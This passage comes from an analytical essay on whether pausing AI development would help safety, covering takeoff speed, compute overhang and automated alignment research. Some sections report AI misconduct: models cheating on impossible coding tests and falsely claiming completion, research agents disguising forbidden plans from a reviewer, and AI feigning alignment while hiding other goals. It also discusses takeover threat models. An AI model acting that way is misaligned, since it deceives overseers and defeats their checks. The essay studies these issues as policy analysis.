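Whether such a burst sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. For example, one AI researcher might write three papers in three months and thereby double the efficiency of its own algorithms, so that two copies can run on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. The pace stays constant if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before. Davidson cited an analysis of image-recognition algorithms by the research group Epoch, which found that the effort had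 slightly less than doubled. That is just low enough for progress to accelerate, but the data were noisy and may not carry over to other kinds of AI.

The objection he took most seriously was that researchers must test their ideas in experiments that occupy many chips for weeks. Many economists he had spoken to expected some such bottleneck, and an extreme version of their view would limit the speed-up to two or three times, however many AIs were doing research. He replied that these AIs could plan experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop runs early, and that some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need little computation to develop. He left the question open because nobody had yet seen a science in which the amount of thinking rose a thousandfold while the equipment stayed the same.

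Davidson asked developers to watch for the acceleration by tracking the pace of software progress, testing whether AI can complete difficult research tasks alone, and measuring how much more their employees get done with AI, including in randomised trials. The results may not agree. For example, he estimates that AI that does 40 per cent of the tasks in AI research makes that research only about 1.8 times as fast.

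## Why would a fast takeoff make a pause decisive?

A delay of six months matters more in a short takeoff than in a long one, but it takes several more assumptions to get from there to the claim that a pause would decide whether people keep control of AI. Different writers supplied different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Making highly capable AI safe takes a certain amount of work, and people can do much of it only when they have systems that are close to dangerous.
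2. A fast takeoff leaves less time than the work takes.
3. Nobody will be able to correct a failure once an AI system can overpower people.
4. A pause adds time that researchers can use.

If all of this is true and the pause is long enough, only people who pause get the work done.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, stated the argument very plainly in a March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wrote that safety progress takes time, and that without enough time at each stage to make sure the next won't destroy humanity, people will fail. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. In his view, anyone who admits that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but still rules out doing so, is in effect planning to die in that case. This is a fair challenge to people who reject restraint on principle, but it has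 less force against those who think a slowdown would itself cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledged in a note that the two dangers trade off against each other.

Alignment research would still take time even with more researchers. Carlsmith called human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow. Even in a large field, researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

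### Getting it right the first time

The argument depends heavily on the claim that a failure will be impossible to repair. Yudkowsky wrote that practically all of the lethality of advanced AI comes from having to get things right "on the first sufficiently-critical try". Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared building a safe AI to building a space probe, which nobody can reach to fix after launch. In their 2025 book, they argue that developers can watch an AI misbehave, retrain it and try again only while it is still unable to kill everyone. Once it is able to, they argue, it must never try, because it would succeed.

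On this view, no earlier experiment can quite test how a system behaves when it has the option of taking over, because the systems in those experiments do not really have it. Optimists reply that people can still learn a lot from the experiments they can do. If an alignment method has kept working through several generations of models, that is some reason to expect it to work on the next.

Experience with one generation of AI systems is a better guide to the next when the two are similar, and the speed of takeoff affects how similar they are. In a slow takeoff, each system is only a little more capable than one that people have already used for a year or more, and they can use the older system to help examine the new one. In a fast takeoff, the system that developers are about to deploy may be far more capable than anything they have had time to study. A slow takeoff does not guarantee that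 anyone uses the time well, however, because developers may check each of a hundred small steps less carefully than they would check one large step.

Nora Belrose argued against any pause in the September 2023 debate, but she agreed that a fast takeoff would be dangerous. She thought almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs, because they leave so little time to evaluate what an AI is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene. However, she expected a gradual takeoff by default, and she opposed a pause because she feared it would bring on a fast one.

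The chance to correct mistakes may also end well before an AI could defeat humans in a conflict. AI systems might be designing their successors by methods that their human supervisors no longer understand, or a government might rely on AI so heavily for its economy and defence that it would not dare to switch the systems off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made this point in an essay titled "The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over". If he is right, researchers have less time to correct mistakes than the length of the takeoff suggests.

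### How long would a pause have to be?

A small inequality makes the claim more precise. It is an invention for illustration, and so are its numbers: none of the writers discussed here uses them. Let W be the months of safety work that people must finish before somebody builds a system able to overpower them. Let T be the months that the takeoff gives them by default, P the length of the pause, and q the fraction of the pause that is useful. A pause is decisive only if

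T < W ≤ T + qP.

The left half means that researchers run out of time without a pause, and the right half means that they finish with one.

Suppose the work takes 18 months, the pause lasts 6 and none of the pause is wasted, so q is 1. The pause is then decisive if T is anywhere from 12 months to just under 18. If the takeoff leaves 36 months, the researchers finish 18 months early without a pause. If it leaves 2 months, the pause gives them only 8 months for 18 months of work, and they fail anyway. The table shows how the range moves when the other numbers change.

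| Work needed (W) | Pause (P) | Useful fraction (q) | Values of T for which the pause is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | 1 | 12 to just under 18 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 0.5 | 15 to just under 18 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 1 | anything under 18 months |
| 10 years | 6 months | 1 | 9.5 to just under 10 years |

The case for a temporary pause concerns modestly fast takeoffs. A pause is decisive only if the takeoff is too short for the necessary safety work, and the shortfall is no longer than the useful part of the pause. A takeoff of days or weeks leaves almost no time for that work, so someone who expects one would need a pause about as long as the work itself. Since nobody knows how long the work will take, they would naturally ask for a pause with no fixed end.

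Most people who want such a stop also think the work is enormous. As Carlsmith describes their position, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even today's geniuses are clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expected this to take more than a decade if it meant altering biological brains, because scientists would have to find a method, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Computer emulations of human brains could work much faster, but he thought the technology was still quite far off, and he cited an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A six-month pause would be far too short for a plan like this.

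Nobody knows T either, but Davidson's estimates give a rough idea of how likely it is to fall in the range where a pause would be decisive. Davidson gave about 25 per cent to a takeoff of less than a year and about 50 per cent to one of less than three. If the difference is spread evenly over the two years in between, a takeoff of 12 to 18 months, the range in which a six-month pause would be decisive if the safety work took 18 months, has a probability of about 6 per cent. An 18-month pause would cover every takeoff shorter than 18 months, which raises the chance to about 31 per cent. These figures are very rough, because the length of Davidson's takeoff may not match the time that safety researchers can use. Even on premises that favour it, though, a six-month pause would be unlikely to be decisive.

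The inequality exaggerates by treating safety as a job that people either finish or don't, when more work probably makes a catastrophe gradually less likely. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sketched five plans for five levels of political will. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent with almost no dedicated effort. These are one researcher's guesses, and the plans differ in effort and cooperation as well as in time, so delay cannot account for the whole difference.

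In one of the intermediate plans, a leading company spends a head start of two to nine months on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* also describes a scenario with a responsible company in the lead, one willing to take very costly actions, such as slowing down for several months. That slowdown is much shorter than the 18 months in the illustration.

If risk falls gradually, a pause too short to be decisive may still be worthwhile. Carlsmith expected the first few years of delay to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest gains first. He also warned against imagining a single pause that produces a great deal of progress before the race resumes as before. Each new generation of models brings new work and a new deadline, so he preferred restraints that apply at every stage and that developers can satisfy by showing the next step is safe.

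### Pausing too early and pausing too late

Gloor argued that people who can't tell how close transformative AI is should err on the side of slowing down too early. He thought it much clearer that slowing down too late is irrecoverably bad than that slowing down too early does serious harm. If transformative AI is more than a decade away even without restrictions, it won't matter much that some developers evade them, because those developers can't yet build anything that threatens humanity. If it is close, nobody can recover the months lost by waiting.

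The asymmetry is real, but it favours restrictions that begin early and stay in place. If developers had stopped for six months in March 2023, they would have been training again by October. The pause would have helped only through work that people finished during it and still found useful years later, which means a low q in the inequality. It might even have done harm, if people who had halted work over models that turned out to be fairly safe refused to do so a second time.

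Gloor's own proposal avoids most of this problem. He wanted lasting limits on training compute, with a commission of experts who could authorise larger runs if they thought them safe and important. He was also willing to wait a little for a well-made system, because a sloppy one might hinder later improvements.

Gloor agreed that in theory the best time to start slowing down would be once alignment research had begun to make progress, since even a few extra months might then be decisive. This is the case in the inequality where T falls just short of W. Some alignment researchers hoped that AI itself would soon produce that progress. Gloor was sceptical, because he expected AI to speed up the parts of research that are easy to delegate but not the hardest parts.

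### Does safety research need stronger models?

Belrose thought researchers would have too little useful work to do in the extra months a pause gave them. She argued that alignment depends on feedback. Researchers watch what a model does, choose a correction and see whether it works, because it is nearly impossible to get a complex system right at the first attempt. A pause would force them to test their ideas on GPT-4 and weaker models, which in her view people could already align pretty well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into saying harmful things, but she considered that a lack of robustness, not of alignment, because a human assistant who sincerely wants to help can also be tricked.

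Belrose regarded the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a pause that had already happened. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thought little of the results. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had admitted that its efforts had failed, most people now saw little relevance in Stuart Russell's programme for machines that learn what people want by assisting them, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had aged poorly. She feared that another long wait for new models would again let plausible mistakes become accepted wisdom.

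Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, disputed what she said about Bostrom, arguing that he had got some things right and had even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander, who followed their long argument for Astral Codex Ten, concluded that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points but that most of his guesses about practical methods now seemed outdated.

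A bigger weakness in the comparison with the years before 2020 is that theorists then had no capable language model to study, while researchers during a pause in 2023 would still have had several, including GPT-4. They understood very little of these models' inner workings.

Gloor considered a thought experiment that favours Belrose, in which somebody spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years before it came out. AI would now be further ahead, but alignment researchers would have spent those years working on a real language model, and people might well prefer that world. Gloor saw some merit in this, but he guessed that researchers would consider GPT-3 a particularly important step because it allowed new kinds of experiment, such as debates between language models. He admitted that most researchers would probably expect still stronger models to make their work easier, but he would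 have been surprised if most of them thought it too early for extra time to help.

Gloor suggested a survey to find out. The closest thing to one in 2023 was Alexander's conversation with a handful of researchers, who said GPT-4 was keeping them busy enough. They are too few to prove much, and people with enough work for six months may not have enough for ten years. The useful fraction of a pause is therefore probably high at the start and lower as the pause goes on. But growth in the number of researchers would make later months more useful, and Gloor cited Christiano's observation that the alignment community was growing faster than the field of machine learning.

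Belrose also argued, without relying on history, that research on alignment and research on capability are almost inseparable. The advances she regarded as real progress in alignment had also made models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This turned text predictors that were hard to control into helpful assistants. She concluded that alignment research might not flourish if capability research stopped. This would be a strong objection to a ban on AI research in general, but it is weaker against a halt to the largest training runs, because researchers could still invent such techniques and try them on existing models.

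### When is good behaviour a good sign?

Belrose argued in part that little alignment work remained. If alignment is easy enough, researchers will finish in time even during a fairly fast takeoff, and a pause adds nothing.

Her main reason for optimism was that developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Gradient descent, the usual training method, uses this access to adjust every number in whichever direction improves the model's score. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, she argued, gradient descent would almost surely weaken that habit, because such planning does not help a model win approval and there are simpler ways to win it. She was also encouraged that the brain's reward circuits reliably give people empathy and parental instincts, even though those circuits are far cruder than the reward systems developers use.

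Many people disagreed with her, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes. According to Astral Codex Ten, they suggested that this kind of training would produce an AI that says nice things to the people who have power over it while secretly having other goals. Such a model would score as well as an honest one as long as its goals didn't affect its answers, so the training wouldn't correct it. Success at making chatbots polite would then be no evidence of real alignment, and might even be a worrying sign. The participants never resolved this disagreement.

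Their disagreement affects whether a pause could ever end. Someone who trusts tests can lift the pause when a model passes them. Advocates of a total stop expect a capable model to fool its examiners, so they would not accept a passed test as a reason to end it.

By 2026 there was evidence against the extreme version of either view. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own figures on how their models behaved when given impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Cheating on a test is far less serious than plotting murder, but training had plainly not removed dishonesty. But Bowkis and colleagues also say that misalignment in current models is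 often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Nobody yet knows whether this will still be true of systems more capable than people.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Since 2023 it has become possible to test how much AI can help with alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied the parts of alignment that people can already measure. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, and most of the AI agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so the company has an interest in the result.

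The researchers chose ten ways in which models go wrong. These included sycophancy (abandoning the truth because the user believes something else), deceiving people, complying with disguised harmful requests, making claims that a source does not support, leaking personal information and seeking power that a task does not require. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five public tests, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. The researchers forbade the agents to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and rejected any method that made the target model significantly worse at mathematics,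 general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for more testing also worked on larger models, including one 4.7 times as large. In improvised conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The contest was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning score was the highest of roughly 150, and the highest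 of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. It is perhaps more informative that 30 fresh runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. If the people had seen something important that the agents missed, the runs with their ideas should have done better.

In an early trial that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

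Some of the work that W stands for has therefore become fast and cheap, at about $4 an hour for an agent compared with $150 for a human researcher. But this is the work whose results can be scored. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test yet, because they are new or were too slight in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring. Others may appear only when an AI works by itself for days, so each experiment takes days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This supports Belrose on one point, since nobody can use GPT-4 to study a failure it does not have.

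The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that had to approve it. None of the reported methods came from cheating. However, the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have been better at it.

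Bowkis and colleagues had argued in May that automating work that has no clear measure of success could go badly wrong, even if the agents never try to sabotage it. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next one is safe, in steps small enough for the older system to handle. The plan requires someone to judge what tests on weaker models show about a stronger one, and to weigh many results together. People are unreliable at this, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people overlook.

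They give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but share an assumption. Suppose each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption and fail together, it is 20 per cent. In most sciences, later work exposes this kind of error, but here developers might deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed.

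All this changes the length of takeoff for which a pause matters. In the invented case of 18 months of work, suppose again that a six-month pause is possible, but that agents can do 12 months of the work ten times as fast while the other 6 still need people. The total falls to 7.2 months. The pause is then unnecessary in a 14-month takeoff, where it used to be decisive, and just long enough in a 2-month takeoff, where it used to be far too short. But agents that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, which would shorten the takeoff and make the 2-month case more likely.

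Automated research makes a pause less valuable if nearly all of the remaining work is measurable, but may make it more valuable if part of that work still takes human time. The second case seems more likely on the evidence of 2026. The agents in the August study did well where a program could score their answers, but no program can yet score the judgement that a much more capable successor is safe. The agents also produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

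Carlsmith is more hopeful about automated alignment research than Gloor was, but he still thinks the agents would need time. He sees this research as the main use of the time gained through restraint, so the rules of a pause must leave people enough computing power and good enough models to do it. The models available during a pause in 2023 could not have done what Opus 4.8 did in the August study.

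## Would a pause make the takeoff after it faster?

In the inequality T < W ≤ T + qP, a pause does not change T, the time that a takeoff leaves for safety work. Belrose and many other opponents thought a pause would shorten that time. They expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving while developers held back, creating an overhang of unused progress that would take effect all at once when the pause ended. Researchers would then gain months with weak models but lose months with strong ones, which is a bad trade if alignment research depends on studying strong models.

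### How an overhang builds up

As Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten, a six-month ban on the largest training runs might slow research on algorithms very slightly, since researchers would have fewer big models to test their ideas on, but it would not slow the improvement of chips. When the ban ended, every company would rush to train a model that used the past six months of progress, and capability would rise in one large jump instead of small steps.

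Belrose also worried about longer pauses. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor PauseAI had proposed stopping chip research, which she thought would be much harder for governments because the same processors go into consumer electronics and scientific computers. The amount of computation a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Better chips would also strengthen existing models. A language model does better when it can draft many answers, compare them and check its own work, and cheaper computation lets it do more of this.

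Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Belrose doubted they would manage this, because she expected a political fight over ending the pause, with growing pressure to end it quickly as countries outside it caught up.

*Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) defines an overhang as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and the rules let them. Other people use the word for the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the much smaller amount needed to run it, which exists without any pause. One reader of the post pointed out that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors but could run it on about eight. Davidson's figure of 100 million AI researchers depends on the same kind of gap.

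### How large would the jump be?

A doubling every 2.5 years is a factor of 1.32 a year, or 0.12 OOM. Davidson's figure for algorithms was 0.4 OOM a year, a factor of 2.5. If a pause slows neither trend, the effective compute that a fixed budget buys grows 3.3 times a year. After a six-month pause, the same budget would buy about 1.8 times as much effective compute (the square root of 3.3), and after a five-year pause, about 400 times as much.

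A pause that also slowed research would leave much less accumulated progress to apply when training resumed. The table shows this for several hypothetical slowdowns, assuming that halving the rate of research halves the orders of magnitude (OOM) gained each year.

| What happens during the pause | Overhang after six months | Overhang after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve at the old rates | 1.8 times | 400 times |
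| Chips improve at the old rate, algorithms at half | 1.4 times | 40 times |
| Both improve at half the old rates | 1.3 times | 20 times |
| Chips improve at the old rate, algorithms stop | 1.15 times | 4 times |

These rates are uncertain, especially for algorithms. Stein-Perlman noted in 2023 that most research on how fast algorithms improve did not concern language models. If chips improved 1.4 times a year and algorithms 3 times, only slightly faster than in the first row, the combined gain would be a factor of about 2 over a six-month pause and about 1,300 over a five-year pause. Small differences in the annual rate hardly change the gain over a short pause but compound over a long one.

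In Davidson's median case, the FLOP gap was about 3.5 OOM. A five-year pause that ended just as the takeoff began could release 2.6 OOM at once, about three quarters of the gap. A six-month pause would release 0.26 OOM, which at his middle speed of 1.3 OOM a year would shorten a takeoff of nearly three years by about two and a half months. In his aggressive case, developers cross a gap of 1 OOM in six months, so the same 0.26 OOM would shorten the takeoff by about seven weeks, more than a quarter of its length. The danger Belrose described is therefore serious for a pause of several years that ends abruptly. It is modest for a six-month pause, though proportionally larger in short takeoffs, where time is scarcest.

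### Would developers catch up?

These figures are upper limits in one respect, because they assume that developers can use the stored progress immediately. Stein-Perlman compared two simple pictures of what happens when a laboratory resumes larger training runs. The laboratory may quickly return to an underlying curve of progress, or progress may resume at its old rate, so that a six-month pause leaves AI six months behind for good. He thought the truth lay somewhere in between but did not know where.

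He suggested asking how good a model would have come from a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, a developer needs little besides computation, and catching up is easy. If it would have been much worse, developers also need knowledge that they can gain only by training models. He thought, for example, that a run of 10^28 operations would go better for a laboratory that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he could not say how much better. How easy it is to catch up also determines whether a leading developer gives up its lead when it pauses, since a developer that can catch up quickly loses little by waiting.

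AI progress also speeds up later progress. Besides the kinds of feedback in Davidson's model, Stein-Perlman pointed out that new models attract talented staff and generate data for later models. He allowed that frightening capabilities might turn the public or governments against AI, but judged that the feedback speeds progress up overall. A pause would interrupt this feedback, so developers would lose more than the time spent waiting. He also doubted that staff who could no longer enlarge training runs would make up for it by finding better algorithms. People cannot easily switch between the two kinds of work, and some algorithmic improvements appear or become worthwhile only in very large runs.

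Even a large overhang is harmless as long as the limit holds. It becomes dangerous if developers evade the limit or if the limit ends suddenly, which could happen if the law expires, a court strikes it down or politicians repeal it for fear of a rival's progress. Stein-Perlman advised planning for the end of any limit when writing it, preferably by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety tests. In an exchange with Belrose, he said he would accept a small overhang in return for a moderate delay. He was more pessimistic about alignment than she was, and more hopeful that research on existing models would help with later ones.

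*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published in 2024, argues that a pause on large training runs would reduce demand for nearly everything that AI progress requires. Companies would invest less in designing and making chips, in research, and in software for very large runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these steps have to happen in order. A chip maker must build a factory before it can fill orders, for example, so extra money at the end of a pause could not make up all the lost time. The author took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence that removing one obstacle would leave developers facing the others.

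The post also argues against people who fear an overhang by using their own premise. They usually think the most useful safety work will happen in the last few years before superintelligence, when researchers have strong models to study. But by default that period may last only about two years. A pause would shorten it much only if developers used up the overhang in months, or in a year at most, and the author thought this unlikely.

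That is a good argument about long pauses, because developers would find it hard to use a 400-fold gain quickly. Anyone who buys cheaper chips can get a fourfold gain, but the remaining factor of 100 comes from methods that nobody has yet combined in a frontier model. The argument is less convincing for a six-month pause, because chip makers would hardly change their plans for so short a time and developers could probably use a 1.8-fold gain in one new training run. A long pause would leave more unused progress than a short one, but also more that developers could not use immediately.

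### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly with its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of sudden progress, and found no good example.

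The land speed record came closest. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and over the next two years the record rose extremely fast, but it did not quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Few people put much money into making the world's fastest car. With more at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made progress smoother.

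Other cases looked like examples of overhang until Heninger examined the cause. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up with its trend, but it had stalled because the next generation required three technical changes at the same time. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in the cost of production. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one person conceded in a reply that something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars. The other great powers' navies did not follow this pattern, and the size of a navy depends largely on the international situation.

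Heninger offered several reasons why a ban might not lead to a leap forward afterwards. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and the rules that replace it often keep some of its restrictions, as the rules on recombinant DNA did after the Asilomar conference. A ban also ends the excitement that a new technology depends on, so investors leave, followed more slowly by students and staff. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for one of its inputs, that input also improves more slowly. This applies to AI, which is one of the main markets for graphics processors, but not to extremely fast cars, which account for practically none of the demand for jet engines. He concluded that AI progress after a ban would more likely continue at its old rate, or a slower one, than leap forward, but he still thought an overhang was plausible enough to worry about.

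A commenter at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by a shortage of research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computation, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier training. This is the main reason to doubt the precedents. Training very large models may also be unusually easy to restart, since a developer can order more computation from an existing data centre. But Heninger's examples are mostly of pauses lasting years, for which the predicted jump is largest. None of the several hundred graphs shows a clear case of such a jump, which is moderately good evidence against it.

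### Had spending reached its ceiling?

Davidson attributed about half of the past growth in training runs to higher spending, which the arithmetic so far has left out. Gloor's answer to the overhang argument centers on spending. During what he called the ramp-up, developers spend more on each run and get more computation per dollar. In the ramped-up period that follows, the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to, so the computation in its runs grows only because chips get cheaper or, much more slowly, because the world economy grows.

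If dangerous AI needs so much computation that nobody can build it before spending reaches its ceiling, developers who train the largest possible models now will get through the rapid growth while the models are still harmless. By the time models are nearly dangerous, training runs can grow only as fast as chips improve. A pause would instead compress years of growth into a short period near the dangerous level. But if dangerous AI arrives while spending is still rising quickly, developers will be able to multiply their spending at the critical moment, so they would have the means for a fast takeoff with or without a pause. In that case, training larger models now would mostly make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

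Gloor argued that an opponent of limits on computation must therefore either be confident that dangerous AI is a long way off or be prepared to lose if it is near. Someone might accept losing in that case as the lesser evil, because early limits would do a great deal of harm if dangerous AI turned out to need much more computation. Gloor was sceptical that the harm would be so great, and he did not think anyone could justify being confident that dangerous AI is a long way off.

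In 2023 the industry was clearly still ramping up spending on training. An estimate from that April put the computing cost of a large language model's final training run at around $40 million, while a big technology company was worth around $1 trillion. A hundredfold increase would have raised the cost to $4 billion, or 0.4 per cent of the company's value.

Things were less clear by 2026. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), estimated that the final training run uses only about a tenth of the computation an AI company devotes to research and development. He based this mainly on one company in one year, with some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese companies. If the figure is typical, a leading developer could still have made its biggest run several times larger by giving up experiments, without buying more chips. But Calero also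 described an industry already short of computing power, where extra spending may raise chip prices for some time before it increases production. So Gloor's ramp-up had apparently not ended, though developers could no longer multiply their total computation simply by paying for more.

It is unclear how the shortage would affect an overhang. Calero thought it would make one smaller, because a pause would not leave chips idle if other customers were waiting for them. But if those customers bought every chip a paused developer gave up, manufacturers would have no reason to slow production, and the developer could compete for the larger supply after the pause.

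### Sooner but slower

Some people took the overhang argument further and concluded that moving quickly in the early years was safer. Altman wrote in 2023 that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and the takeoff after it to be slow. He thought an early arrival would make coordination easier and leave less of an overhang.

Supporters of this argument agree with Belrose that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, and they argue that a takeoff is more likely to be slow if it comes early. In 2023 the few companies that could train a frontier model were all Western, most of them took the risk seriously, and their need for enormous data centres made them easy to identify. Later there might be more such companies, in more countries, with less caution and more chips available to them. Supporters also argue that a month during the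 takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because safety research, regulation and public adjustment all go better when people can see powerful systems at work.

People who make this argument can accept that a late, slow takeoff would be better still, but they doubt that waiting would produce one. Critics answered that developers can't choose a slow takeoff either, because spending more can bring AI forward but the speed of the takeoff depends mostly on the technology. Others thought hardware would be easier to restrain than the argument assumes, because advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain in which a few firms could slow everyone down. Gloor doubted that people would use the time during a slow takeoff as carefully as its advocates hoped. He expected AI assistants to be everywhere quite quickly, speeding everything up without making the world any safer.

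The supply of chips is a further difficulty, because companies make more chips when AI is doing well. The race that was supposed to use up the spare hardware led companies to produce much more of it. Critics later pointed out that AI progress had greatly accelerated chip production and had even led companies to restart nuclear power plants to supply data centres.

One commenter estimated that a six-month pause would store up three months of progress, assuming that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress and that a pause stops only the algorithmic part. On that estimate, people would gain six months with current models and lose three months with stronger ones, so the pause would be worthwhile if a month with the stronger models is worth less than two months with current ones.

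Davidson's figures lead to the same result by a different calculation. Spending accounted for half of the past growth in effective compute, and hardware for only a tenth. If algorithms and hardware both keep improving during a six-month pause but developers do not make up the missed growth in spending, three months' worth of progress accumulates for use after the pause. If only hardware keeps improving, less than three weeks' worth accumulates. If algorithms and hardware both keep improving and developers also make up the spending, they recover all six months of progress, so the pause adds time early only by taking the same amount away later.

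The value of a late month is harder to estimate. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with AI agents that did alignment research makes it more plausible that a late month could be worth more than two early ones, at least for work that a program can score. But a late month is valuable only to people who have some freedom to use it, and companies racing to deploy the same generation of models may spend little of it on safety.

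### A model in which a pause backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* is a small mathematical model of the overhang argument. Its author, who wrote it as a contribution to the pause debate, defined takeoff more narrowly than Davidson, as the explosive growth that starts once AI can do more than about 90 per cent of cognitive work. The model estimates the greatest speed of that growth. Capability is the sum of three logarithms:

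capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

The takeoff starts when the sum reaches 36, corresponding to the 10^36 operations in Davidson's middle estimate. Each of the three terms has a limited pool of possible improvement, its overhang, and developers use up a certain percentage of what remains in each pool every year. After the takeoff starts they do so about a hundred times faster, with allowance for the fact that new software takes less time to put to use than new supercomputers. The speed of the takeoff is then the sum, over the three pools, of

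initial size × fraction remaining × rate of use.

The takeoff always starts at the same total amount of progress, so developers who reach that point with more investment must have drawn less on another source of progress. Software is the largest source and the one they can use up most quickly, so the takeoff is fastest when much of the possible software progress remains.

More investment also increases the number of AI researchers. A hundredfold increase in spending on a training run pays for a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data. If training takes the same time as before, the supercomputer can then run ten times as many copies of the model. The author assumes that the copies' research also has diminishing returns, so the speed of software research grows with the fourth root of investment, or about threefold for a hundredfold increase in spending.

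The author compared a baseline with a case in which developers used up the investment pool three times as fast before the takeoff. The faster spending raised the takeoff's peak speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the effect of the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author chose several of the parameters somewhat arbitrarily and stressed that the absolute numbers mean little. Extra early investment made no difference to the speed when spending would have reached its maximum before the takeoff anyway, as in Gloor's ramped-up period.

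The author reached the conclusion in the title by analogy. A pause that mainly held back software research would also leave more potential software improvements unused at the start of the takeoff, making it faster. Research on software efficiency, including open-source work, might slow the takeoff.

But most people who proposed a pause in 2023 wanted to limit the size of training runs. In the model, such a limit holds back investment while software research continues, the opposite of the case in which takeoff was twice as fast. Developers would reach the threshold with less of the software pool left and fewer copies to run, so takeoff should be slower. The model is evidence against a ban on algorithmic research and against the idea that heavy early investment leads to a gentle takeoff. It gives some support to a limit on computation, though the paper's title might lead a reader to reject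 one.

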